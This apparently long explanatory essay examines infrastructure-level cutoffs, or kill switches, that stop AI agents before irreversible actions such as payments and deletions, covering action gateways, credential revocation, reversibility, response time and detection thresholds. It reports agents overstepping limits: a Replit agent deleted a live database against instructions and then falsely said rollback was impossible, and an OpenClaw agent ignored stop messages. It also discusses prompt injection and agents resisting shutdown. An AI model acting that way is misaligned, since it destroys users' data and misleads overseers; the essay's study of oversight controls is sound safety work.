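# Infrastructure-level cutoffs that stop AI systems before irreversible actions

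## What an infrastructure-level cutoff is

An infrastructure-level cutoff stops an artificial intelligence (AI) system from outside the AI model by taking away something the system needs in order to act, such as a software tool, a password, a network connection, a computing service, a chip or electricity. The popular name is "kill switch". Interest has grown because companies now let AI systems move money, change records and operate software with little supervision, and some of these actions are irreversible. Stopping a system after such an action is of limited use, so the main question about any cutoff is when it can prevent the harm.

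No single button can shut down the most powerful AI systems, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). A company can turn off individual servers, but these systems run across many of them. Companies instead build layers of controls, and the products called kill switches block different things. The one that the security company CrowdStrike (2026) introduced in November controls access to AI models. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, has an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks an AI system's passwords and keys. Axios reports that an operator can use it on one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account.

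### From a model's output to an action

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI model as a computer program that processes inputs and generates outputs, and an AI system as one or more models combined with other components. It defines an agent as an AI that makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks and interacts with its environment with little or no human oversight.

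Stopping an AI system depends on how it interacts with its environment. A language model produces text and, according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "never runs anything on its own". A developer gives the model a list of tools and describes the information each one requires. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request that names the tool and supplies that information. An ordinary program reads the request, runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next output. The loop continues until the model outputs something other than a tool request.

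The program usually needs a credential to run the operation, which means a password, key or token that lets it use an account or service. Agents use such keys and tokens to prove their identity to services and to one another, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain.

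In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) argues that a model's output has no effect until a program executes it. If someone asks a model to send an email, the model outputs a request, and the program that holds the account determines whether the email is sent. The same is true of output in which a model resists its own shutdown. Because the program is conventional software, conventional measures such as revoking a credential, closing an account or severing a connection will stop it, whatever the model produces.

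This is the basic case for cutoffs, and it seems correct for everything that passes through the program, but it does not cover people who act on the model's output themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a model without tools can still have consequences, because a well-meaning user may follow a mistaken recommendation. An accountant who reads a model's text and makes the payment by hand also turns output into action, and revoking the agent's credential would not stop the accountant.

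It also matters who runs the program. The customer runs most tools, but Anthropic runs web search, code execution and a few others on its own servers, where one request may trigger several searches or pieces of code before the customer gets a response. The customer can leave those tools switched off, but its software cannot hold an operation that never passes through it. Perez therefore makes the possibility of a halt depend on who controls the program's permissions as well as on what the program may do.

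### One payment, traced

A hypothetical company has an agent that can pay suppliers and delete stored records. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar agent, which handles procurement and has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. In their scenario, an attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and can then alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

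Suppose an invoice for €18,000 arrives. Someone can apply a cutoff at several places, called cut points, between the model's output and the supplier's bank account.

1. The model, running on chips in a data centre, outputs a request to use the payment tool, with an account number and an amount. No money has moved. The cut point here is the computing service: without servers, chips or power, the model produces no requests.
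2. The company's program receives the request. An operator can end the program.
3. The program passes the request to an action gateway, which is software between an agent and its tools that allows, holds or denies each requested action. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes one such product, from Amazon's cloud business. It checks every request that reaches the gateway against written rules, outside the agent's own code, and a rule can require an approval before a transfer. The company can set the gateway to deny payments, or to deny everything.
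4. The payment tool attaches the credential by which the bank recognises the company. If the company has revoked the credential, the bank rejects the instruction.
5. The instruction travels to the bank over a network link, which the company can block.
6. The bank debits the account and sends the money on. The company has no cut point left. It can ask the supplier for the money back.

What a cutoff stops depends on where the company applies it. Shutting down the model prevents all later requests, for payments or anything else, but does not stop an instruction already sent to the bank. Revoking the bank credential blocks any instruction that has not yet reached the bank but leaves the agent running. Perez observes that a halted AI system leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions in transit, and that a clean stop has to close each of them.

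The agent can also delete records, but those requests go to a different tool, use a different credential and probably never leave the company's own network. Blocking all access to the bank would therefore not stop the deletions.

### What the definition takes in and leaves out

"Outside the model" means that the stop works whatever the model outputs. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes the same idea as a control plane, separate from the model's reasoning loop, that revokes tokens and keys. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) traces the idea to industrial practice. An emergency-stop button or a nuclear reactor's control rods can halt a process from outside it.

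An infrastructure-level cutoff takes away something the system needs, so measures that only slow a system down don't count. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. Congress in July, makes a similar distinction. It would have the Department of Homeland Security require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop inference (the running of a trained model), cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the technology down. The bill lists throttling separately, among graduated measures that the department would have to consider.

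People often discuss four other safeguards in the same breath as cutoffs.

If a model refuses to request a payment, no payment happens, but this safeguard depends on the model. The Australian Signals Directorate warns of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email. An invoice could also carry such instructions. With a cutoff in place, the payment fails even if the attack succeeds and the model outputs the payment request.

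A pause in AI development concerns systems that do not exist yet, so a company could support one and still have no way to stop a payment agent it already uses. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to pace the automated development of AI, and in September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators and coordinated checkpoints on capabilities. Perez notes that these proposals leave open how anyone would stop a system that is already running.

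Human review after a payment establishes what happened and may lead someone to use a cutoff before the next one, but it cannot stop the payment under review. It may also be slow. In the procurement scenario, for example, the logs look legitimate because the attacker acted under the agent's trusted identity. But if a person must approve a payment beforehand, the gateway holds the request until they answer, so that person is working at a cut point.

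Rollback restores an earlier state, for instance by copying deleted records back from a backup. A cutoff stops the system, but a successful interruption, as Perez puts it, "does not itself undo what the system has already done". The two work well together, because a company with a tested backup loses some hours of work, rather than its records, if a cutoff comes late.

### Two hard cases

The first hard case is a text message that tells an agent to halt. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, reported that an agent running on the OpenClaw software had started deleting the emails in her inbox. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she had told the agent to ask for approval first, and she repeatedly messaged it to stop. By her account, the agent lost the approval instruction when the software condensed the earlier conversation. "I couldn't stop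 it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted in International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. She ran to the computer that hosted the agent and terminated the agent there.

Ending the program on the computer was a cutoff, and it worked. Her messages were not, because they were only further input to the model, and their effect depended on what the model produced in response. This is one person's report of one incident, but Lee and colleagues have tested written stop signals more systematically. They placed halting text in the second web page that an agent visited while it carried out a harmful task, using 550 harmful prompts across eight scenarios. They tried four kinds of text: a direct command, a string of characters that an algorithm had optimised to provoke refusals, a legal warning, and a hidden passage that they had developed by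 trial against several models. Every agent that reached the page was certain to receive the text, so the halting rates they measured are upper limits on what the method would achieve in practice. Even so, halting was probabilistic and varied strongly with the underlying model. All four texts also halted agents that were doing legitimate work.

Lee and colleagues call this an "External AI Kill Switch". The signal does come from outside the agent, but it is not a cutoff under the definition used here because it removes nothing. A small design change would make the same message a trigger, the signal that sets off a cutoff. The messaging software would have to recognise the word "stop" and end the program before the model received any text.

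A spending limit is harder to classify. Gateway rules like those AWS offers can keep a running total of spending and hold it under a budget. If an agent may pay out €50,000 a day, it loses the ability to pay once it has used up that sum, whatever the model outputs. This meets the definition of a cutoff, with the total as the trigger. The cutoff is narrow because it does not affect deletions, and it allows an €18,000 payment to a fraudster if that is the first payment of the day.

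A cap of €20,000 on any single payment works differently because it leaves the agent with its payment tool. If the gateway denies a request for €30,000, the model can make two requests for €15,000, and both will pass. The cap is better described as a refusal criterion, a condition set in advance under which a model, a gateway or a responsible person must refuse. The distinction is thin, since a rule that denies every payment amounts to removing the payment tool.

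### The argument for cutoffs, in six conditions

A common response to worries about advanced AI is that people can just switch it off. Sienicki and Sienicki write that disconnecting a model on known infrastructure, revoking its permissions or shutting down its hardware is often practical and effective. But the response assumes that people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. They also distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it contributes to, which may continue through other copies, other software or people who have already acted on the output. They add that an organisation with full legal authority and physical access may still find it hard to intervene if it has no workable alternative to the system.

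*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) recommends asking of any deployment which actions are materially irreversible and which resources turn a recommendation into a change in the world. Perez adds the assumption that the system may resist being stopped. A train resists only through its momentum, but a sufficiently capable agent can model its stopping mechanism and act to defeat it.

Put together, the argument is that a cutoff can prevent irreversible harm if six conditions hold.

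1. Someone can recognise the irreversible step beforehand. The company has to know which payments and deletions it could not reverse, and mark them before the agent reaches them.
2. The stop arrives in time. It has to take effect before the last reversible point, the latest moment at which stopping still prevents the irreversible effect.
3. The stop covers every path of action. Revoking the bank credential achieves little if the agent can also pay with a company card, or if a second copy of it is running elsewhere.
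4. The system cannot defeat the stop. Nothing that the model outputs and the program executes may disable the cutoff, restore what it removed or conceal the signs that would set it off.
5. Halting does less harm than continuing. If wages or hospital supplies depend on the agent's payments, the company needs another way to make them.
6. Someone with authority, or a rule with authority behind it, actually uses the cutoff.

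None of the six requires the model to behave well, which is much of their appeal. The first also doesn't require anyone to suspect danger. Sienicki and Sienicki note that some safeguards prevent hazardous actions without anyone having detected a specific threat. For example, a company can have its gateway hold every permanent deletion, even when nothing seems wrong.

Whether a switch meets the six conditions depends on the particular action and deployment. Revoking the bank credential might meet all six for tomorrow's supplier payments but do nothing for the records.

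## What makes an action irreversible

The first of the six conditions is that someone can recognise the irreversible step before the agent takes it. Very few effects are strictly impossible to undo, so for a cutoff, an action counts as irreversible if nobody can undo its effects soon enough and cheaply enough to matter to the people affected. For example, a company that loses its customer records can usually rebuild them from paper, emails and phone calls if it spends enough money, but it may lose the customers before it finishes.

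### Time, cost and the person affected

The same deletion can be reversible or irreversible, depending on how soon the data is needed. A backup that takes three days to restore is good enough for old invoices, but useless to a hospital that needs a patient's allergy records tonight. Reversibility also depends on whose losses are counted. If an agent pays wages into the wrong accounts, the company may recover the money within a month, but an employee who missed the rent may have lost their flat.

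Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes. Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, change nothing in the outside world. Reversible actions have an exact inverse, as creating a file can be undone by deleting it. Compensable actions have no inverse but allow an acceptable repair, such as sending a correction after a mistaken email or cancelling a ticket for a fee. Irreversible actions, such as settling a payment or deleting unique data without a backup, allow no repair or only a prohibitively expensive one. Zhai and colleagues prove that once an irreversible action conflicts with what the user now wants, no planning method can fully satisfy the user. The proof adds little to the definitions, but the advice they draw from it is sound. Even a better model cannot recall a settled payment, so the company has to change the tools or move the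 irreversible steps to the end of the work.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets a stricter test for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the party responsible for the agent must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet the first requirement without meeting the other two.

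Restoring an earlier state can also harm a third person. When Waghmare and Sufi returned a file to its state before an agent's edit, they erased whatever a colleague had written since. A merge that kept both sets of changes worked when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but it left overlapping edits unresolved.

Permanent losses are common among reported failures. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Among the reports that showed whether recovery was possible, 40% described damage that was partly or wholly unrecoverable, 29% described damage that took substantial effort to repair, and 31% described damage that was easy to repair. People are more likely to post about a permanent loss than about a file they quickly restored, so the 40% probably overstates the share of failures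 that are unrecoverable in ordinary use.

### The last reversible point

The last reversible point, after which a stop comes too late, often differs from the moment when the agent acts. If an agent schedules an email at eight o'clock for delivery at nine, someone has an hour to cancel it. A train needs time to brake, so its last reversible point comes that long before a collision.

| Action | Last reversible point | What remains possible afterwards |
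|---|---|---|
| Payment | Before settlement, when the transfer becomes final | Asking the payee to return the money, or suing |
| Deletion with a working backup | When the backup expires or someone overwrites it | Partial reconstruction |
| Deletion without a backup | Before the deletion | Partial reconstruction |
| Publication of a secret | Before the first outsider reads it | Limiting further use |
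| Copying of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Before the copy leaves the owner's machines | Pursuing whoever holds the copy |
| Injury | Before the harm to the body | Treatment and compensation |

Once the payment instruction has reached the bank, the company can no longer cancel the transfer on its own, although the bank may still be able to. The payment therefore fails Waghmare and Sufi's second requirement before it settles.

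Secrets also differ in whether a leaked copy can be made worthless. "A leaked credential cannot be unread," as Zhong and colleagues put it, but the owner of a leaked password can replace it so that the old one no longer works, which nobody can do with a medical history. Copied model weights are more like the medical history. Whoever holds them can run the model on other machines and make more copies, and the original owner's cutoffs cannot stop any of them.

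People may be unable to tell when an injury becomes irreversible. Perez recounts the death of a man whose clothing caught in an escalator at a station in Massachusetts in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. At some point, presumably during those minutes, stopping the escalator was no longer enough to save him, and no bystander could have known when. If people can't tell when harm becomes irreversible, the only safe rule is to stop at the first sign of danger.

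### What it is worth to keep a choice open

A company that knows which steps are irreversible knows where it should accept a delay. The economic argument for this comes from *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), which considers developing wild land when the benefits of preserving it are uncertain and nobody can restore it afterwards.

Suppose an agent proposes deleting an old archive to save €10,000 in future storage costs. There is a 20% chance that a lawsuit will require the archive, in which case not having it would cost the company €40,000. The expected value of deleting today is 10,000 − 0.2 × 40,000 = €2,000, and the value of keeping the archive for good is zero, so comparing only these two options favours deletion.

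But suppose the company will know in a month whether anyone has sued, and a month's storage costs €1,000. If it waits, there is an 80% chance that it can delete the archive safely and save the remaining €9,000. Otherwise it keeps the archive. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 9,000 = €7,200. If the company waited a month and still had to decide without the news, it would expect to gain only €1,000, so the news is worth €6,200.

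Economists call this amount the quasi-option value. It does not depend on any dislike of risk, since the calculation uses plain averages. The OECD lists three requirements for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. If the company could restore the archive at no cost, it could delete today and still respond to a lawsuit, so waiting would gain it nothing. Waiting would also gain it nothing if no new information were going to arrive.

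Delay can be irreversible too, which limits this argument. The OECD notes that investment and policy costs may be as irreversible as the benefits a project destroys. In the example, suppose there is also a 10% chance that an intruder copies the archive during the month, at a cost of €60,000. The expected loss of €6,000 reduces the value of waiting to €1,200, and the company should delete today. A rule that always holds irreversible actions therefore assumes that delay is harmless, which is true for most supplier payments but not for a security fix during an attack.

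### Reversibility in reinforcement learning

Researchers tried to make machines recognise irreversible steps well before language-model agents existed. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. If a robot learning this way pushes an object out of reach, it cannot continue to practise until a person puts the object back.

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies (rules for choosing actions) together, one to do the task and a reset policy to return everything to the starting position. Before the program takes an action *a* in a state *s*, it computes Q_reset(*s*, *a*), an estimate of how well the reset policy would do afterwards. In the simplest case, this is the probability of getting back. The program takes the action only if Q_reset is above a threshold, and otherwise the reset policy takes over. In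 a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced the number of manual resets by 78% without lengthening the task. A simulated cheetah that could run off a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets as under ordinary training.

The check is much like an action gateway, except that it relies on an estimate the program learned from failures. The program treated a state as irreversible only after a set number of failed attempts to leave it. Learning this way is acceptable in a simulation, but not with a company's bank account.

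Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, trained a program to predict which of two events from past runs came first. If one event always precedes the other, as an intact vase precedes a broken one, an irreversible step probably lies between them. Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* reports that this method improved play in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them back. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method for judging reversibility within a fixed window of time, which misses slower ways of undoing an action, and for using a single threshold that needs retuning for each environment.

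To limit side effects, Krakovna and colleagues proposed "relative reachability", a method that Waghmare and Sufi describe as penalising an agent for reducing the set of states it can still reach. An agent trained this way has a reason to walk around a vase instead of breaking it, even if nobody has told it that vases matter.

### Whether language-model agents recognise irreversible steps

A language model can learn what payments and deletions do from its training text, without trial and error, but it may still fail to apply that knowledge before it acts. In *From Interaction to Impact* (2024), no model rated the overall impact of actions in phone apps with more than 60% accuracy, and reversibility was among the labels the models predicted poorly.

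*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 newer models on 263 pairs of tasks. One version of each task was safe to carry out, and the other contained a single flaw, such as conflicting evidence or a missing tool, that meant the model should not act. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. The models were no more careful when acting would change something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of flawed tasks that involved changes and 61.8% of those that only asked for information. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before flagging that the rebooking instructions were contradictory.

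*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tests more recent models, and its test is closer to the question of lost options. The agent plays a puzzle in which it may read records and then travel back in time once to change an event. Whatever it has read stays true, so reading the wrong record can block the change it needs. Claude Haiku 5.5 read the harmful record in 28% of episodes, GPT-6 Luna in 39%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 56% and DeepSeek Flash in only 4%. When Zhang attached the same general warning to every record, including harmless ones, the rates for the first three models fell to 3%, 6% and 1%. A time-travel puzzle is very different from a payment system, but the result suggests that these three models can work out which step closes off an option and often don't do so unless reminded at that step.

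Sometimes an agent lacks the information to tell that a command will do damage. Zhong and colleagues tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command, such as one that formats code, also destroyed files. Claude Code avoided the damage in one task. When the file system showed it what each command had changed and let it undo those changes, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight.

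The alternative is for people to label the tools in advance. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools, with AI assistance, on a five-level scale of reversibility. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, again with AI assistance, the new ratings matched the draft in only 75 cases and were more severe in 67. Much of the disagreement was about who could carry out a recovery and whether outsiders might have noticed the change, which a general label cannot settle for a particular company. Unlabelled tools go into the most severe class. That default seems right, because a missing label then leads to an unnecessary approval instead of an unguarded deletion. It also makes it possible to meet the first condition without relying on the model's judgement, at least for actions that pass through the gateway.

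### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a software development platform. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted the app's live database during a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent changes, even though it had instructions not to proceed without human approval. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

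Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back. The agent replied that a rollback was impossible in this case and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. In a post on 18 July, which LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin repeated this and added, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already said a rollback reverts database changes. Fortune credits Lemkin with recovering the data, while a Fast Company report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* still described Lemkin as unable to roll back, though it also quoted Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, on the company's backups.

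The best-known example of a supposedly irreversible action by an AI agent was therefore reversible. Lemkin at first had no reason to try the remedy because he believed the agent, and a short-lived backup could have expired in the meantime. A model's statement about recoverability is unverified output, and the way to check it is to inspect the backup system and attempt a restoration. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement. Masad announced that development databases would be automatically separated from live ones, along with improvements to rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

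### When only the sequence is irreversible

Suppose an agent deletes the backup of a company's customer records to free up space. The company can still make another backup from the live records. The agent then deletes the live records, an action the company's rules list as reversible on the assumption that a backup exists. The company can no longer recover the records, although it could have recovered from either deletion alone.

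A fixed label on the deletion tool can't reflect this, so the gateway has to check, just before the second deletion, that the backup still exists. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gate. At every turn, it reconstructs the current state, searches for a series of steps that would undo the proposed action, and gives the series the score of its weakest step. Steps scoring 0.9, 0.95 and 0 therefore give a result of 0, and the gate refuses any action that scores below 0.8. The gate raised average task scores in eight of 18 combinations of model and task area, mostly for weaker models, and often lowered them for stronger ones. Task scores do not measure prevented harm, so the trial shows more clearly how the gate hinders tasks than how much harm it prevents.

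Similarly, reading a confidential file and visiting a website may each be harmless, but an agent that does both can leak the file's contents. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore treats any action that could send data to an unapproved destination as irreversible once the agent has read data in that session. They replayed 2,158 recorded runs and could identify the harmful action in 29 of the successful attacks. Their rule would have held that action for approval in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that distinguished only reading from writing. All 11 additional catches came from treating a web visit as a possible leak. The rule added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs.

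### Moving the last reversible point later

Engineers can often move the last reversible point later. With soft deletion, the delete command only hides a record, and a separate process erases it after, say, 30 days. A settlement delay does the same for payments. For example, the company's gateway could hold every transfer to a new supplier for a day. By the quasi-option argument, either delay helps only if someone uses the time to check for mistakes.

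YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, stages an agent's changes. The agent sees its edits as if they had been applied, but the original files stay untouched until the user commits the changes. The agent cannot commit them itself. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code with YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time and needed the user's attention 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 without it. The weak point is the final review, since a user who commits changes without reading them can still lose files.

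Staged release limits how much becomes irreversible at once. A company can let a new agent pay 1% of its invoices before it pays the rest, so that an early error affects only a few payments. A developer can first offer a model through its own servers, where it can still withdraw access, and decide later whether to publish the weights.

These delays leave time for a thief to steal records that the company has hidden but not erased, and they make an honest supplier wait a day for payment. They also can't take back a secret that has already reached an outsider. YoloFS can undo an agent's changes to a file but can't undo the agent having read it, so it asks the user before the agent opens a sensitive file.

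## Whether the warning comes in time

Soft deletion and settlement delays give people more time to stop a mistake. The second condition is that the stop arrives within that time. Someone, or some program, has to detect the danger, decide to stop the agent and send the command, and the command then has to take effect. A cutoff can prevent the harm only if

*t*(detect) + *t*(decide) + *t*(send) + *t*(effect) < *T*,

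where *T* is the time from the first detectable sign of danger to the last reversible point. The delay before a command takes effect is easy to forget. For example, a chip that needs a regularly renewed licence may keep running until its current licence expires.

Suppose the payment agent goes wrong and makes an irreversible payment of €18,000 every two seconds. The company's monitoring takes 5 seconds to detect the problem, an employee takes 60 seconds to decide what to do, and revoking the bank credential takes 30 seconds. About 47 payments go through in those 95 seconds, and the company loses €846,000.

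Whether this stop came in time depends on the harm. It came too late to prevent the 47 payments. But if losing €1 million would bankrupt the company, the stop prevented bankruptcy with 17 seconds to spare, because the 56th payment would have brought the loss to that amount after 112 seconds. Letting software revoke the credential without human approval would reduce the delay to 35 seconds and the loss to 17 payments, but the software would also act on every false alarm.

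### Process safety time

IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, calls the time available the "process safety time." Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) defines it as the period between a failure in the process, or in its ordinary controls, and the hazardous event that follows if the safety system does nothing.

The usable time is shorter than the time between the failure and the accident. In a 2025 podcast from the safety consultancy Kenexis, its president Ed Marszal describes a reactor whose cooling pump fails. The coolant keeps flowing for a while, the reactor then warms slowly, and the safety system cannot react until its sensor reaches the trigger temperature. Only the time between that moment and the explosion can be used to prevent it. Marszal sits on the standard's committee, which plans to base the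 requirement on this shorter period, although the set of standards that IEC (2026) sells still contains the 2016 text. A company would overestimate its usable time in the same way if it counted from the moment an agent read a malicious invoice, because its monitoring may have nothing to detect until the agent requests the payment.

*Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) estimates the time left after an alarm by dividing the distance to the danger point by the speed of approach. The faulty payment agent spends €9,000 a second. If an alarm sounds at €100,000 of unexplained payments and the company fails at €1 million, 100 seconds remain, just enough for the 90 seconds it takes to decide and revoke the agent's access. Setting the alarm lower would leave more time but would set it off more often in normal business. IEC guidance (2003) puts the trigger between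 the normal operating range and the hazardous value, with an allowance for the system's response.

The standard does allow a person to be part of the safety system, as Britain's safety regulator, the HSE, notes in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*. But Akintoye and Harrow report that the recommended minimum time for an operator to detect and understand a safety alarm, decide what to do and act is 20 to 30 minutes. They simulated three faults in a distillation column, found that each left far less time than that, and concluded that an alarm to an operator would not be an effective safeguard. The 60-second decision in the payment example is therefore optimistic. An operator who needed 20 minutes in all would let 600 payments through.

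Engineers also leave a margin, and a common rule of thumb is that a safety system should respond in less than half the process safety time. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, calls the rule somewhat arbitrary and argues that the margin should cover how much the response will slow as valves stick and sensors foul. Over ten years, the rule allows the response to slow by about 7% a year. A company's ability to stop an agent can deteriorate too, for instance when the employee who knows the procedure leaves, so the company should time its response in regular drills. The definition in EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* adds that the response must be fast enough under worst-case conditions, which for a payment agent probably means on a Sunday night.

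### Holding each payment or stopping after detection

An action gateway can hold each payment until someone approves it, so a slow review delays the payment instead of losing the company money.

The disadvantage is that every payment has to wait for a reviewer. The agent requests 30 payments a minute, and a reviewer who spends a minute on each can handle only one a minute. The company would need 30 reviewers to keep up. With one reviewer, the queue would grow by 29 payments a minute. Reviewers under that pressure will probably start approving payments without reading them.

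Automatic rules are fast enough to check every action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) puts a typical agent action at roughly 100 milliseconds to several seconds, and a rule check at less than a millisecond if it runs next to the agent. The company could check every payment by rule and send only unusual ones to a person. If one payment in 50 needed review, a single reviewer could keep up. But a rule blocks only what its writer foresaw. If an attacker has changed a known supplier's account number in the company's own records, a rule that checks payments against those records will allow payments to the new account, and the company will have to detect the fraud and stop the agent afterwards.

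Holding a payment also allows time for the facts to change between approval and payment. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ties each approval to the facts that justified it, cancels the approval if those facts change, and checks again just before the action goes ahead. In a scripted replay of 42 cases, the system identified 15 approvals that later changes had invalidated. It held 14 of the actions in time and had to compensate for one that had already taken effect. The baseline was a system designed never to recheck, so the result demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often approvals become outdated in practice.

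### How sure to be before cutting

Monitoring rarely gives certainty, so the company has to decide how much suspicion justifies a halt. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is about to cause harm, *L* the cost of that harm, and *C* the cost of a needless halt, which can be large if other people depend on the agent. If the company halts, the halt is needless with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. If it lets the agent continue, the expected cost is *pL*. Halting is cheaper when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

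*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If a needless halt costs €500 and a fraudulent payment costs €18,000, the threshold for halting the agent is a fraud probability of 500 / 18,500, or 2.7%. The company should therefore halt the agent long before it believes fraud is likely.

This assumes that the halt always arrives in time. If it does so only with probability *q*, the threshold becomes *C* / (*C* + *qL*). The threshold is 5.3% if the halt arrives in time in half of cases, and a halt that always arrives too late is never worthwhile.

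When dangerous actions are rare, even a low threshold for the probability of danger is hard to reach. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 99% of dangerous actions but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Among a million actions, it would catch 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms would be correct. An alarm therefore raises the probability that an action is dangerous almost a hundredfold, but only from 0.01% to about 1%.

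Since 1% is below the 2.7% threshold, the company should not halt the whole agent on a single alarm. Holding one payment is much cheaper. If a review costs €5, the threshold for a hold is about 0.03%, so the company should hold every payment that triggers an alarm and let the rest through, because their risk is below 0.01%. A second detector of the same quality could then resolve many of the alarms. If its errors were independent of the first's, two alarms together would raise the probability to about 50%, well above the threshold for halting the agent. In practice, two detectors often make the same mistakes, in which case the second alarm raises the probability less.

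The same calculation supports holding some actions for review even when no alarm has gone off. If a wrongful deletion would cost €1 million, a €5 review is worthwhile whenever the probability that the deletion is wrongful exceeds 0.0005%. The base rate is 0.01%, so the company should review every such deletion.

Recent monitoring systems use graded responses. *DreamGuard* (2026) passes, holds or blocks each action before it runs. *StepSafe* (2026) marks the first action that reveals preparation for harm and the first that is itself unsafe. The correct response is to ask once the AI system reaches the first marked action and to stop once it reaches the second.

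### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the U.S. stockbroker Knight Capital made trades that eventually cost it more than $460 million, because it could not stop its own software quickly enough. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying them.

A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still held a disused function called Power Peg, which could no longer detect when a customer's order was complete and so kept sending orders. While processing 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second.

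Knight had a warning well before the first of these trades. From 8:01 that morning, one of its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so the firm had 89 minutes to find the fault. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts, did not display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. The technology team looked for the cause while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg there too. The SEC concluded that staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. People can often stop a problem before they diagnose it. Perez recounts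 that in July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face stopped an intrusion without knowing its source, and that four days later OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents.

An automatic limit would have responded far faster than any of Knight's staff. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent orders. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. If these positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in about a second. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but its order router had none.

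The SEC's Market Access Rule already prohibited this. Since 2011, it has required brokers to have controls that block erroneous or duplicate orders, and orders above preset credit or capital limits. These controls work like an action gateway, because they check an order before it becomes a trade. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*.

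Market-wide trading halts begin only after a fall in prices has been detected. Under thresholds in force since 2013, U.S. exchanges stop all stock trading, usually for 15 minutes, if the S&P 500 share index falls by 7% or 13% in a day, and for the rest of the day if it falls by 20%. They halted trading on four days in March 2020. A halt gives traders time to think, but it does not reverse the trades that caused the fall. A single broker can also ruin itself without moving the index far enough to trigger a halt.

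### Predicting a violation several steps ahead

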